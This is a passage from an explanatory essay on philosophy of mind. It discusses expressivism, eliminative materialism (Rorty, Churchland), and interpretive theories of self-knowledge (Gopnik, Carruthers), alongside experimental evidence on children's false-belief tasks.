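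Expression does less to explain why anyone should believe the speaker. If a remark expresses pain, the speaker is in pain, but listeners have to judge whether it does. Suppose a nervous patient cries "That hurts!" before the dentist's drill has touched him. He is sincere, and the dentist may reasonably conclude that he has mistaken fear for pain. Bar-On can describe this as a failure to express pain rather than a mistaken judgement. Either way, the dentist can believe most patients only because those who cry out or say they are in pain usually are. People should therefore trust what others say about themselves because it is reliable, though expression explains why they seldom ask for reasons.

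Wittgenstein's refusal to speak of knowledge seems too strong. A patient who says his tooth hurts can use this fact in deciding whether to have it pulled, and he can remember it the next day. Bar-On accepts that people have such knowledge, and an account like hers allows the same act to both express a mental state and assert a truth that the speaker is entitled to rely on. Sellars would add that speakers are entitled to rely on it only if they understand what they have said and could answer a challenge to it.

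The expressive view also doesn't cover some self-ascriptions. When the woman at the bus stop says, "A minute ago I was thinking about my sister", she can't be voicing that thought if it has already passed. She has to remember it, and her listener has to rely on her memory.

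## Whether people could be trained to report in other terms

If people learned from Jones to say "I am thinking that it's raining", another teacher might have taught them to say something else. The philosophers Paul Feyerabend, Richard Rorty and Paul Churchland, who accepted Sellars's attack on the Given, argued between the 1960s and the 1980s that people could report their inner states in the vocabulary of brain science. Their position, called eliminative materialism, allows that everyday words for mental states might drop out of use, as "phlogiston" did when chemists stopped believing that burning things give off a special substance.

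### Demons, tables and pains

In *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories*, Rorty (1965) imagines a tribe that blames each illness on a different kind of demon. After eating sacred mushrooms, its witch-doctors see a blue demon with a long nose beside epileptics and a fat red one beside people with pneumonia. They treat pneumonia with a mould that they know the red demon dislikes.

A visiting scientist would say that germs cause pneumonia and that the mushrooms cause hallucinations. A clever witch-doctor could reply that the scientist has only shown that demons turn up wherever germs do, and that it takes both to make someone ill. Rorty admits that no failed prediction need refute this reply. But the witch-doctor then has to explain why only witch-doctors can see demons, and why germs can't cause diseases by themselves. The scientist avoids both puzzles, and for Rorty this is reason enough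 to say that there are no demons.

The tribe used the word "demon" both to explain illness and to report what the witch-doctors saw. People use "pain" in both ways too. They use it to explain why a man limps, and he uses it to report how his leg feels. Rorty suggests that terms from brain science could take over both uses. A future scientist might tell the man that he had been reporting the stimulation of his C-fibres all along, and ask him to use those words from now on. Philosophers of the time used C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, as a stand-in for whatever happens in the nervous system when someone is in pain.

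Rorty explains why it sounds absurd to say that nobody has ever been in pain by comparing pains with tables. Physicists could in principle describe a table as a cloud of molecules and never use the word "table", but nobody concludes that there are no tables. He thinks the only relevant difference from demons is that the tribe could easily give up the word "demon", whereas giving up "table" or "pain" would be very inconvenient. He therefore expects people to go on talking about pain, and claims only that they could stop "at no greater cost than an inconvenient linguistic reform".

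Reports of demons and reports of pain seem to differ in more than convenience. A witch-doctor who reports a fat red demon by the bed is wrong, because nothing fat and red is there. But the man with the sore leg who says he is in pain is right, if pain is the stimulation of C-fibres. Rorty partly accepts this, saying that people who reported sensations in the past need not have had any false beliefs, whereas Feyerabend thought that they did. But if the old reports were true, a change of vocabulary gives nobody a reason to deny that there are pains.

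### Learning to report brain states directly

Rorty argues that people could learn to report what their brains are doing without inferring it, because what they can report directly depends on their training, as Sellars had argued about theoretical terms. If pain is the stimulation of C-fibres, the adults who taught a child to say "I'm in pain" were already training her to respond to her C-fibres. She could learn to report that stimulation with a new phrase, without needing a new sense organ.

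Rorty imagines teaching children with a portable encephalograph, a device that records the brain's electrical activity. Whenever a particular brain process occurs, the device plays the word for it in the child's ear. This resembles the training for the kidney virus, except that the machine detects the state in the brain, while Dick's trainers had to judge from symptoms. The children would also have to practise with the sound off, or they might only learn to repeat what they heard.

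Churchland generalized the idea in *Scientific Realism and the Plasticity of Mind* (1979). In a passage that Garfield quotes, he points out that an infant can feel thirst or pain but cannot yet judge that it is thirsty or in pain, because it lacks those concepts. Adults get them from what Churchland calls the P-theory, the common-sense theory that explains what people do by what they believe, want and feel. He describes self-perception as "conceptual responses to one's internal states". A person who had learned a different theory would respond to the same states with different concepts.

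In *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* (1985), Churchland compares learning to report inner states in new terms with training in music. A beginner hears a chord as a single sound, but a trained musician can hear its notes and name the kind of chord. Wine tasters likewise learn to pick out ingredients in what once seemed a single taste. Churchland suggests that people who had thoroughly learned neuroscience might come to recognise dopamine levels in parts of their own brains.

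The musician can learn this because different notes already affect the ear differently. Nobody knows in advance whether a person's dopamine level affects what they say in a way that training could strengthen, and Sellars expected such training to work for only some states. Learners would also have to understand the theory. A child could learn to say "C-fibres" when something hurt without understanding nerves, just as Brandom's novice could say "ping" and "pong" without understanding Toltec pottery.

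Thoughts would be harder than pains to report in neural terms. Rorty leaves thoughts out of his 1965 argument because they raise separate problems about meaning. Dick can put "I think" in front of any sentence. To report his thoughts in neural terms, he would need a separate description for each of thousands of thoughts, such as the thought that it is raining, unless neuroscientists found a regular way to get from sentences to descriptions of brain states. A vocabulary that kept the words "that it is raining" would be easier to learn, but it would also keep the central idea of Jones's theory, that thoughts have meaning as remarks do.

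### Whether a brain measurement could overrule a report

People might change the words they use about themselves and keep their authority over reports of their own states, but Rorty thought they could lose that authority too. In *Incorrigibility as the mark of the mental* (1970, reprinted in 2014), he argued that thoughts and sensations differ from physical things because people treat sincere first-person reports of them as incorrigible. Tortoreto (2024), in *Privileged Accessibility as Incorrigibility*, explains that a person's belief is incorrigible in this sense if there is no accepted procedure whose result would make it rational to believe the opposite, though the person may still be wrong.

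Rorty applied the strict rule only to passing thoughts and sensations. He called reports of beliefs, desires and other lasting states nearly incorrigible, because later behaviour can be evidence against them. For example, if a woman says she believes the ice is safe but refuses to step on it, her friends may conclude that she doesn't believe it.

The rule is a matter of how people treat each other's reports, so they could give it up. In *More On Incorrigibility* (1974), Rorty says that being mental resembles "being a capital crime", a status that new legislation can end. Brandom (2026) contrasts this with later eliminativism about beliefs and desires. On Rorty's view, people have minds as long as they treat some reports as beyond correction, whereas if the later view is right, materialism was true all along, whatever people's practices were.

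The comparison with crime suggests less would be lost than Rorty's conclusion implies. When a country abolishes the death penalty, murder stops being a capital crime, but people can still commit murder. Likewise, if others stopped deferring to the woman at the bus stop, she could still think it was about to rain. Sellars never gave reports as much authority as Rorty describes, since he let behaviour count against them.

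Rorty had already argued in 1965 that people could use brain measurements to overrule someone's report of his own pain. He was answering Kurt Baier, who held that no physiological theory could show someone that he was mistaken in thinking he was in pain. Rorty imagines a time when scientists have long explained pain by a brain process that is the same in everyone. A man then burns himself. The process occurs in his brain, and he behaves as if he were in pain, but he sincerely denies feeling any. Rorty argues that nothing could settle whether the man has misjudged his sensation or has never learned that the word "pain" covers what burns feel like. Other people can therefore grant that nobody who understands the word is ever wrong about his own pain, and still overrule this man by denying that he understands it.

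The murmuring machines would give them a standard way of doing so. At first, engineers would calibrate the machines against the reports of people who had learned the word "pain" in the ordinary way. Later, Rorty thinks, the word would come to mean whatever the machines identified as pain, much as "metre" came to mean the length of a standard bar.

Redefining the word would not show that the man had been wrong about how he felt. To show that, the machine would need a good record in cases of disagreement, as Dick did before his neighbours deferred to him. An instrument can have such a record even if people first calibrated it by their own judgement. People judged heat by touch before they had thermometers, and they now trust a thermometer over touch, partly because it also predicts when water will boil. A pain machine would likewise have to predict more than what people say, such as who will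 limp and whom a painkiller will help. Rorty's man is easy to overrule because his behaviour supports the machine's reading. But Rorty concedes that a large number of people like him would put the theory in danger.

Tortoreto considers the Hogan twins, who may have access to the same sensations. They are joined at the head, their brains are connected, and they report direct awareness of each other's sensations. Tortoreto argues that both twins' reports would still be incorrigible, because no outside observation could correct either one. But if one twin said that the other was in pain and the other denied it, people would have two direct reports to weigh against each other. If one twin proved more reliable in such disagreements, people could start using her reports to correct her sister's.

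### From a fallible theory to no thoughts

Churchland's argument goes further than Rorty's of 1965, because it covers beliefs and thoughts and concludes that they may not exist. In outline, it has four steps:

1. People report their thoughts using the concepts of a theory.
2. Theories can be false.
3. All these reports may therefore be false.
4. Better concepts may therefore replace the ones people use now.

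Sellars's story supports the opening claim only as an account of where the concepts came from, but Churchland needs the concepts to still depend on the theory. Garfield compares words for thoughts to "nervous", once a highly scientific term and now an everyday word that people use without relying on any scientific theory. He thinks they changed in the same way once everyone had learned them from Jones. Churchland could reply that "witch" was an everyday word too. But people can tell that someone is nervous before an exam whatever they believe about nerves, whereas nobody is a witch, in the old sense, without magical powers. The dispute therefore depends on how much of Jones's theory has to be true for there to be any thoughts.

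Garfield accepts that Jones's theory is empirical and could be false, but this possibility is not evidence that it is false. As evidence against the theory, Churchland argued in a 1981 paper that common-sense psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, learning or mental illness, and has hardly advanced since the ancient Greeks. These failures show that the theory is incomplete, but they are weaker evidence that it is wrong where it seems to work, as when it explains why someone took an umbrella.

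A false theory can also be about real things. Ancient astronomers thought Venus went round the earth, but they were right when they reported seeing it in the evening sky. Reports of thoughts would all be false only if Jones's theory were so wrong that nothing in people came close to fitting it. Garfield adds that most statements beginning "I believe" only express a belief, so a false theory of inner states would not make them false.

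People can also replace a concept without showing that it was false. A music student may learn to call a chord "minor" instead of "sad", even though the chord did sound sad. If people learned to report their thoughts in neural terms, they would need a separate argument to show that they had never had thoughts.

### Whether the Given returns

Garfield also accuses Churchland, Feyerabend and Rorty of bringing back the Given, which all three reject. He thinks their view implies that people report their beliefs in two stages, first observing an inner state and then using a theory to infer what it is. To support that inference, the observation would already have to present the state as being of some kind. People would then know what kinds of states they were in before applying any theory, which Sellars said was impossible. Garfield contrasts this with seeing a tree, where a sensation helps to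 cause the perception but the person observes only the tree. In self-observation, the inner state would be both the cause and the thing observed.

This objection works against anyone who treats every statement about one's own beliefs as a theoretical conclusion, but it is less clear that Churchland does. His phrase "conceptual responses" suggests a trained response with no earlier observation behind it, which is also how Sellars describes Dick's report. Dick's thought, too, is both the cause of his report and what the report is about, so if that were enough to bring back the Given, Sellars's own account would bring it back. Garfield's objection does show that the new training would have to teach people to respond to a brain state directly in neural terms, without first noticing a pain and then translating the word.

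### Sellars's realism and the common ground

Triplett and deVries say that treating Sellars himself as an eliminativist is "a serious misreading". They say he regards Jones's theory as sketchy but essentially correct, and that his view allows for thoughts to be explained eventually in terms of the nervous system. Learning what thoughts consist of would not show that there are none, just as chemists did not show that there was no water when they discovered what it consists of.

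Sellars's realism still depends on how good the theory is. If Jones's theory failed badly enough, people could lose their reason to believe in thoughts. Sellars and Churchland disagree about how well it has done.

They both accept that people can be wrong about their own states, that outside evidence can correct them, and that people can learn new and finer ways of describing themselves. Suppose a patient can say only that her leg hurts, and her doctor teaches her to distinguish a burning pain from a cramp. The difference may help the doctor tell a damaged nerve from a strained muscle. With practice, the patient can report either kind of pain without inference, in words she learned from someone with a theory about it. Her earlier report was less informative but still true.

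## The view that the directness of self-knowledge is an illusion

Sellars and Churchland both think that training can remove the inference from a self-report. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and the philosopher Peter Carruthers doubt this for reports of beliefs, desires and decisions. They think people keep interpreting evidence about their own minds all their lives, but so quickly that they don't notice. If they are right, Jones taught Dick to feel that he knows his thoughts directly, but Dick still infers them from evidence.

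### Gopnik on expertise

In *How we know our minds* (1993), Gopnik rejects the common view that people know their own minds from experience and other minds by inference. On her account, young children develop a theory of mind, and at about four they come to see the mind as something that represents the world and can get it wrong. This changes what they say about both themselves and others. Her main evidence is that many three-year-olds make similar mistakes about their own minds and other people's.

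Gopnik explains why self-knowledge still feels direct by comparing it with expertise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection gives two of her examples. A chess expert seems simply to see that a move is strong, and an experienced doctor seems to see at once that a patient has cancer. Both rely on a large body of theory but no longer notice themselves using it. Gopnik suggests that everyone is this kind of expert about beliefs and desires.

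The comparison shows that a feeling of directness is weak evidence that someone isn't using a theory. It does not show that people use a theory to know their own thoughts, because knowledge that really was direct would presumably feel direct too. The cases also differ in that the chess player can remember working out moves slowly, but nobody remembers having to work out that they were thinking about lunch. Gopnik could reply that people learn about minds too early to remember it, just as they don't remember learning their first language.

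People can also say what they are thinking while they sit still and silent, with no behaviour to interpret. Gopnik allows for this by granting them "genuinely direct and special access to certain kinds of first-person evidence". She thinks they may vaguely detect that some mental activity is going on, and that they easily override this evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she never develops an account of this access, which leaves her theory incomplete. The woman at the bus stop might learn from a vague sense of activity that she was thinking hard, but she could hardly learn from it that she was thinking about rain and not about her sister.

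One of the commentaries published with Gopnik's article explains the children's mistakes differently. A three-year-old may be directly aware of what she thinks, but not yet understand that her thought represents something and could misrepresent it. She would then need a theory to understand what a belief is, but not to find out what she believes. Sellars would object to the commentary's claim that this awareness is "directly given", but he also separates learning the concept of a thought from being able to apply it directly.

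### Carruthers on interpreting oneself

In *How we know our own minds* (2009), Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion but argues that evidence from children's development does not help to settle the matter. Psychologists use the word "mindreading" for working out other people's mental states from their behaviour and circumstances. Carruthers thinks a single mental faculty does this, and that people learn about their own beliefs and decisions by applying it to themselves. He developed the theory in his book *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) and summarised it in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011).

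To interpret a smile or a remark, the mindreading faculty must receive what a person sees and hears. Carruthers thinks it also receives sensations, mental images and inner speech, as long as the person attends to them. It does not receive judgements or decisions. Suppose the woman at the bus stop says to herself, "Here it comes." On Carruthers's theory, she would learn what she was thinking as follows:

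1. She judges that it is about to rain. Her mindreading faculty has no access to this judgement.
2. The judgement helps to cause the inner sentence "Here it comes", perhaps with an image of a wet street.
3. Her mindreading faculty receives the sentence and the image.
4. It interprets them in the light of her circumstances. The sky is dark and the bus isn't due for ten minutes, so "it" must be the rain.
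5. She comes to believe that she is thinking that it is about to rain.

If the woman said the same words aloud, her friend could interpret them in the same way. The woman has more evidence than her friend because only she has access to her inner speech and images.

Carruthers does not apply this account to every mental state. In his review of *The Opacity of Mind* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Byrne points out that, on Carruthers's view, people need no interpretation to know what they are seeing or picturing, or that they currently feel a liking for something. Byrne therefore finds the book's title misleading, since much of the mind is not opaque on this view. He also calls Carruthers the heir of Ryle, who suggested earlier that people learn what they are thinking from their "silent soliloquy" as well as from their behaviour.

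### Why the interpreting goes unnoticed

Carruthers suggests that the mindreading faculty contains two rules, which may be inborn or learned:

- If someone thinks that they are in a mental state, then they are in it.
- If someone thinks that they are not in a mental state, then they are not in it.

These rules are useful shortcuts for interpreting other people. If a friend believes that he is hungry, it is usually safe to conclude that he is. When people apply the rules to themselves, however, they leave no room for error. A woman who asks whether she might be wrong about what she is thinking will find the question baffling until she remembers cases of self-deception or reads some psychology.

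The rules also affect how people understand speech. When a friend at the bus stop says, "Here it comes," the listener's mindreading faculty allows for ambiguity and deceit. If its first interpretation has little support, or a mistake would have serious consequences, it prompts the listener to consider other possibilities. The listener may then notice that they are interpreting. When the woman says the same words to herself, the rules imply that she can't be wrong about her own thought, so nothing prompts her to look for another meaning.

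Carruthers argues that his theory explains why people believe they have direct access to their own thoughts better than the suggestion that they believe it because it is true. Reports about one's own mind are generally reliable, but so is vision, and philosophers have often been sceptical about vision. According to Carruthers, none has been sceptical about knowledge of their own thoughts. General reliability therefore doesn't explain why people thought error about their own thoughts was impossible.

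Byrne replies that this explains why people think they can't be wrong about their thoughts, which is different from thinking that they know them without interpretation. He doubts that ordinary people have any opinion about whether interpretation is involved. They might not be surprised to learn that they understand their inner speech the same way they understand other people's remarks. Sellars is in a similar position, because he never held that people are infallible about their thoughts.

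### Where the two theories depart from Sellars

All three think that people understand their own minds with the same public concepts they use to explain what others do. They also agree that these concepts work much like those of a theory, although *Sellars on thoughts and beliefs* (2011) warns against the common claim that Sellars took them to be theoretical concepts. On that paper's reading, he modelled everyday psychological explanation on theoretical reasoning but did not think a scientific theory could replace it.

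They disagree about how a thought leads to knowledge of it:

- **Sellars:** thought → meta-thought.
- **Gopnik:** thought → behaviour and vague inner experience → application of a theory → belief about the thought.
- **Carruthers:** thought → inner speech, imagery and behaviour → interpretation → belief about the thought.

Gopnik thinks practice would make Dick faster at applying Jones's theory, but that he would still depend on the evidence. Sellars thinks training changes what causes the report. One might test this with a version of the kidney-virus procedure. If the trainers could hide Dick's behaviour from him and he still reported his thoughts accurately and in detail, this would count against Gopnik's theory, which implies that Dick would have only vague evidence left. It would not count against Carruthers, because Dick would still have his inner speech and images. To decide between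 Carruthers and Sellars, the trainers would have to remove those too.

Another difference is whether people know what they think before they say it. In a comment on Carruthers's essay, the philosopher Jordi Fernández says that he knows he believes there are no clowns on Jupiter, although he has done nothing he could interpret as a sign of that belief. Carruthers replies that the question prompts a search of memory, and the result leads directly to the words "I believe there are no clowns on Jupiter." On this account, the speaker learns what he believes from saying these words, aloud or silently, and has no belief about his belief until then.

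This is close to Rosenthal's account, on which Dick can say "I think it's raining" in place of "It's raining". But Rosenthal holds that the second sentence, "I think it's raining", expresses a meta-thought Dick already has, while Carruthers holds that Dick has no such thought until he hears himself speak. Sellars also wrote that people can hear themselves think, but he meant that a candid remark is itself a thought spoken aloud, whereas Carruthers takes the remark to be evidence of a separate thought behind it.

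Fernández also asks how someone could be justified in treating inner speech as a sign of what they believe. It seems they would first have to compare the two, which would require direct access to their beliefs. Carruthers answers that people accept what others say without first making such a comparison, and that an interpretation counts as knowledge if the process behind it is generally reliable.

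Sellars also requires people to recognise that their reports are reliable, but he could answer Fernández without assuming direct access. If a man at a party says to himself that he wants to go home, then leaves early and is cheerful on the way, his behaviour supports what he said. After enough such cases he would have reason to trust his inner speech, as Dick came to trust his own reports.

### Three questions about inference

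Calling a report "inferential" may be an answer to any of three questions:

- Does the person reason their way to the report?
- Does the person's brain compute the answer from cues?
- Could other people use the same cues?

Brandom's physicist reports a mu-meson when she sees its trail, without reasoning from the trail's shape. Her brain still has to process the light from the trail, and a trained colleague beside her could use the same light.

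A chess master may see that a move is strong and then have to calculate for several minutes to explain why. He finds these reasons only afterwards, so he can't have reached his judgment by reasoning from them. But his brain still used the positions of the pieces, which everyone in the room can see.

Ordinary vision requires a great deal of computation. Georges Rey, another philosopher who commented on Carruthers's essay, notes that the brain has to turn flat patterns of stimulation on the retina into a three-dimensional scene. A theorem by Shimon Ullman helps explain this by showing that an object's shape can be inferred from the way its image moves. But a woman who sees a chair has no beliefs about her retinas, so she can't be reasoning from such beliefs.

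| Case | Does the person reason? | Does the brain compute from cues? | Could others use the same cues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist reporting a particle | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chess master seeing a strong move | No | Yes | Yes |
| Woman seeing a chair | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dick before his training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dick after his training, for Sellars | No | Sellars leaves this open | No |
| Self-knowledge, for Gopnik | Not that they notice | Yes | Mostly |
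| Self-knowledge, for Carruthers | Not that they notice | Yes | Only the behaviour and circumstances |

Unconscious processing alone does not make a report inferential in Sellars's sense. Someone who infers one thing from another believes the premise, can be asked to defend it, and has reason to give up the conclusion if the premise turns out to be false. None of this is true of the woman and the patterns on her retinas. If every computation in the brain were an inference, people would infer their own thoughts, but they would also infer what they see, so self-knowledge would be no less direct than sight.

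In a passage that Byrne quotes, Carruthers defines an interpretive process as one that uses information about a person's circumstances, their behaviour or the rest of their recent mental life. By this definition, seeing that a tomato is red is not interpretive, however much computation it takes, but working out that "Here it comes" expressed a thought about rain is, because it depends on knowing about the sky and the bus.

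This kind of interpretation also resembles reasoning more than vision does. The woman believes that the bus isn't due, and if she learned that it had been coming round the corner, she might change her mind about what she had been thinking. But she did not consciously use this belief as a premise, and may never have considered that her words could have meant anything else. The substantive question is whether her self-ascription depends on such information at all. If it does, whether to call this an unconscious inference is partly a choice of words.

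Carruthers considers the defence that self-knowledge is direct for the person, whatever the brain is doing. Philosophers of perception defend the directness of sight in this way. He argues that this defence does not work for self-knowledge, because the traditional claim is that people know their own thoughts in a different way from other people's, and this claim is false if the brain uses the same kind of process for both.

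His argument works against philosophers who think that only self-knowledge is direct, but not against Sellars, who holds that physicists can report particles directly too. Sellars's view also helps answer a common objection to later theories of mindreading, that people often just see that a friend is angry and don't need a theory to work it out. Sellars can accept that they see it. Anger is not visible in the way that red is, and people may need something like a theory to have the concept of anger, but they can still learn to apply it at a glance.

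Sellars also does not need to suppose that every direct report was once a slow inference. In his story, people could say directly what they were disposed to say even before Jones invented his theory. He can leave it to scientists to find out what happens in the brain when someone makes a direct report.

It follows that if Tom knew Dick well enough, he could learn to report Dick's thoughts without reasoning. Tom would still depend on Dick's face and behaviour, whereas Dick would not. Sellars's distinction between self-knowledge and knowledge of others is therefore mainly about what causes the report. Carruthers does disagree with Sellars about that cause. If people can learn about their thoughts only from inner speech, images and behaviour, then a thought never leads to a meta-thought in the direct way Sellars describes.

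Carruthers disagrees more completely with the Australian philosopher D. M. Armstrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Armstrong called introspection "completely non-inferential" and compared it with feeling pressure on one's back. He accepted that people make unconscious inferences, so his claim was about the process in the brain as well as what the person notices.

### Which question matters for authority

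Suppose Dick says that he is thinking about his brother, and Tom has to decide whether to believe him. Whether Dick has evidence that Tom lacks matters more to Tom than whether Dick reasoned or how much his brain had to compute, which make little difference. If they had the same evidence and interpreted it in the same way, they would always agree, and Tom would learn nothing about Dick's thoughts by asking him.

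On Carruthers's theory, Dick has evidence that Tom lacks, because only Dick has access to his inner speech and images. Byrne argues that interpretation is therefore compatible with a good deal of privileged access, meaning that people's beliefs about their own minds are more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about other minds. He adds that access without interpretation would not guarantee this privilege, because people might use that access badly. Interpretation rules out only the claim that people are infallible.

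Carruthers notes that extra evidence does not always make people more accurate, because they may misinterpret it. Fernández had suggested that people have authority about their own minds if they are more reliable about themselves than about others. Carruthers argues that a small advantage in accuracy would not be enough, and asks whether anyone would call it authority if people were right about themselves 80% of the time and about others 75%. In his view, authority requires that others can't normally overrule what a person says about their own mind.

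A calculation shows how little such an advantage would amount to. Suppose Dick and Tom each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about Dick's thoughts, and their errors are unrelated. Tom is right on 75 of them in every case:

| Dick's correct answers | Disagreements | Disagreements in which Dick is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45 | 15 |
| 80 | 35 | 20 |
| 96 | 27 | 24 |

With Carruthers's figures (the middle row), Dick is right in only 57% of the disagreements, so Tom would have little reason to defer to him. If Dick were right 96% of the time, Tom should nearly always defer, even if Dick reached every answer by interpreting his inner speech. If Dick were right only 60% of the time, Tom should usually trust his own judgement, although Dick would still have evidence that Tom lacked. Dick's authority therefore depends on his private evidence making him much more accurate than Tom. Carruthers regards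 it as an open empirical question whether people are more reliable about themselves than about others.

Rey doubts that inner speech and images could make people accurate enough. He describes lying awake with an ache in his leg, an advertising jingle in his head, images of Paris and a memory of a minor encounter with a neighbour. He would be confident that he was looking forward to Paris, resented the neighbour and wished the jingle would stop. But he doesn't see how he could work out these attitudes from the sounds and images, which come to him almost at random and serve no purpose.

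Rey proposes that the brain attaches tags to some of its representations, much as a computer marks files with ".doc" or ".jpg". A tag might mark a representation as a hope or a doubt, and the person could use it to say which it was. He accepts that people sometimes interpret themselves and may overlook their tags when their attention is elsewhere. He therefore disagrees with Carruthers about what evidence people have, not about whether they make unconscious inferences.

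Carruthers replies in his book that someone lying still also has feelings and images of movement to interpret, which might be enough. Rey thinks Carruthers has to show that they usually are enough. Rey adds that if Carruthers is right, people should be less accurate about their thoughts when they lie still with their eyes closed than when they are active, because they have less evidence to interpret. Rey knew of no studies that had measured how reliable people are about such states.

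How people arrive at their self-reports also affects whether they can tell when to doubt them. John, the necktie seller, learned not to trust his eyes under electric light, and a physicist can warn her colleagues that the cloud chamber is working badly. If Carruthers is right, people seldom get a similar warning about their own thoughts, because their first interpretation seems certain even when the evidence for it is thin. They may then sound equally sure whether they are right or wrong. Sellars expected Dick to check only that his rationality was not massively impaired. On Carruthers's theory, Dick could pass this check and still misread an inner sentence because his circumstances were misleading.

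## Evidence from children's and adults' mistakes about their own minds

Gopnik and Carruthers both cite experiments in which people are confident but wrong about their own minds. Gopnik relies on the mistakes of three-year-olds, and Carruthers on adults who give false reasons for what they do. Sellars was concerned with people's current thoughts, whereas most of these experiments test what people say about a belief they have since given up or about the cause of an action.

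### The candy box

In an experiment that Gopnik and Janet Astington published in 1988, children saw a candy box and then discovered that it held pencils. The researchers asked them what another child, Nicky, would think was in the box, and what they themselves had thought when they first saw it. Many three-year-olds answer "pencils" to both questions. In a version with a tube of Smarties, about 70% of three-year-olds say they had thought it held pencils. Researchers usually begin by asking the children what is in the box, so these children are wrong about something they said aloud a minute or two earlier.

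Children who were wrong about Nicky also tended to be wrong about themselves. *Finding our inner scientist* (Gopnik, 2004) summarises research indicating that, by the age of four, children understand that both they and other people can falsely believe there are candies in the box. If children knew their own beliefs directly and had to work out everyone else's, we would expect them to find the question about themselves much easier.

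Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies of how children understand false beliefs. They compared 117 results from questions about the child's own belief with 118 from similar questions about another person's. They found no significant difference, and the youngest children did almost equally badly on both, which was strong support for Gopnik. Children did worse than chance until about three years and five months, and better than chance from the age of four.

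In the meta-analysis, the difference between self and other also appeared to change with age, though this fell short of statistical significance. In *Growing out of your own mind*, Sobel (2023) followed this up with 91 papers and data sets and found that three-year-olds did slightly better on their own earlier belief, while older children did slightly better on someone else's. The same pattern appeared in 1,231 children from his own laboratory, who were right 52% of the time about themselves and 55% about others.

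A single study would probably have missed an effect this small. When Sobel drew simulated samples from his data, only about 11% of the samples with 30 children in each age group showed the change with age. With 200 in each group, only 44% did. Gopnik's theory gives no reason to expect a difference between the two questions, and direct access alone would not explain why older children do worse on the question about themselves. Sobel suggests that three-year-olds have some direct access to their beliefs, and that for older children the question becomes a test of memory, with their new knowledge of the box distorting what they remember.

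Nichols and Stich also treat the candy-box mistake as a problem of memory. On their account, the inborn monitor leaves the child with a weak memory of having believed there was candy in the box. But her theory of mind at this age includes the assumption that people believe what is true, so she also infers that she believed there were pencils, and she usually gives this answer. They admit that this would be an arbitrary assumption without independent evidence, and they find some in an experiment by Tim German and Alan Leslie. A child hid a biscuit, someone moved it, and the child looked in the wrong place. Children who then watched a video of their own search were much more likely to say that they had held a false belief than children who watched another child in the same situation were to say this of that child.

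Both videos showed the same kind of behaviour, so the children must have remembered something more about their own case. They could have remembered a belief about their belief, as Nichols and Stich suppose, or they could have remembered seeing the biscuit in its first hiding place. A child who remembers seeing it there can work out where she must have thought it was.

In 1991, Heinz Wimmer and Michael Hartl changed the candy-box task so that the box contained sweets at first, and the researcher swapped them for pencils while the child watched. More three-year-olds then correctly said that they had thought there were sweets inside. They evidently understood the question and could think back to before the swap. This fits Gopnik's view that children work out their past beliefs from a rule about what people believe. It doesn't rule out a monitor, because both would give the same answer here.

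Another of Gopnik's experiments shows that the accuracy of children's reports depends on when researchers ask. She and Virginia Slaughter asked children just before snack time whether they were hungry. The hungry ones said yes and ate as much as they wanted. Nichols and Stich report that 30–40% of the three-year-olds then denied having been hungry before the snack, though they had reported their hunger correctly while they felt it. Similarly, a child who can't say what she used to think about the box may still have known what she thought at the time.

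The candy-box results have more to do with how children acquire the concept of belief. Gopnik reports that children with many brothers and sisters acquire it sooner. She also describes an experiment in which researchers showed children that their predictions about other people's actions were wrong. A month later, these children were more likely to understand false beliefs than children who had not seen such evidence. This supports Sellars's claim that people learn psychological concepts from public evidence, but the researchers did not train anyone to report their own thoughts.

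Passing the test at four may not show that a child has the adult concept. Gonzales (2015), in *The Role of Introspection in Children's Developing Theory of Mind*, describes a version by William Fabricius and colleagues in which the researcher takes the pencils out of the candy box and puts candy back in. Many four- and five-year-olds who pass the usual test say that a newcomer will think there are pencils inside. They seem to reason that someone who hasn't looked doesn't know what is inside and so will get it wrong. Children don't pass both versions until they are six or seven.

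### Tasks on which children do better about themselves

Nichols and Stich argue that on several tasks, children perform differently when asked about their own minds than when asked about other people's. In one task, a child looks at a drawing of a turtle that seems to lie on its back from one side of the table and to stand on its feet from the other. Between 33% and 50% of three-year-olds could say how the turtle looked to the person opposite. When children changed seats, 75% could say how it had looked to them before.

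The contrast is even larger for imagination. More than 80% of three-year-olds could say whether they had first thought of a blue dog or a red balloon. But when children watched television characters who sat on a bench and pretended to be on an aeroplane, 90% of the three-year-olds said the characters were thinking about sitting on a bench.

Gopnik could reply that these tasks differ in more than whose mind the child has to describe. A child who has changed seats only has to remember a picture of a turtle on its back, but to describe what the person opposite sees, she has to work out a view she has never had. In the imagination task, the researcher told her to think of a blue dog and later of a red balloon, so she could answer by remembering the instructions, which anyone in the room could have heard. Nichols and Stich themselves say that the pretending and imagining tasks are not an exact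 match.

Questions about knowledge and ignorance allow a closer comparison, because researchers can ask people about themselves and about others in nearly the same words. In a 1988 study by Wimmer and colleagues, one child looked into a box and another did not. Three-year-olds were better at saying whether they knew what was inside than whether the other child did. Of three further studies in the next two years, one found the same difference and two found none.

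Gonzales traces part of the conflict to how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a girl always knows whether she herself knows what is in the box, but can only guess whether the other child knows. She answers both questions twice, once when only she has looked and once when only the other child has. Wimmer's group would pass her on "self" if she got both questions about herself right, and on "other" if she got both questions about the other child right. She would pass "self" every time and "other" a quarter of the time. Bradford Pillow, who found no difference, paired the two answers given on the same occasion. Each pair would contain one certain answer and one guess, so she would pass half the time whichever child had looked, and the results would not show that she was better at answering about herself.

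This doesn't explain the other study that found no difference, which scored children the same way Wimmer's group did. Gonzales suspects that its warm-up questions taught children that they and the other person always had opposite answers. In his own two studies, with 66 and 43 children, three- and four-year-olds again did better on questions about themselves than on questions about the other person.

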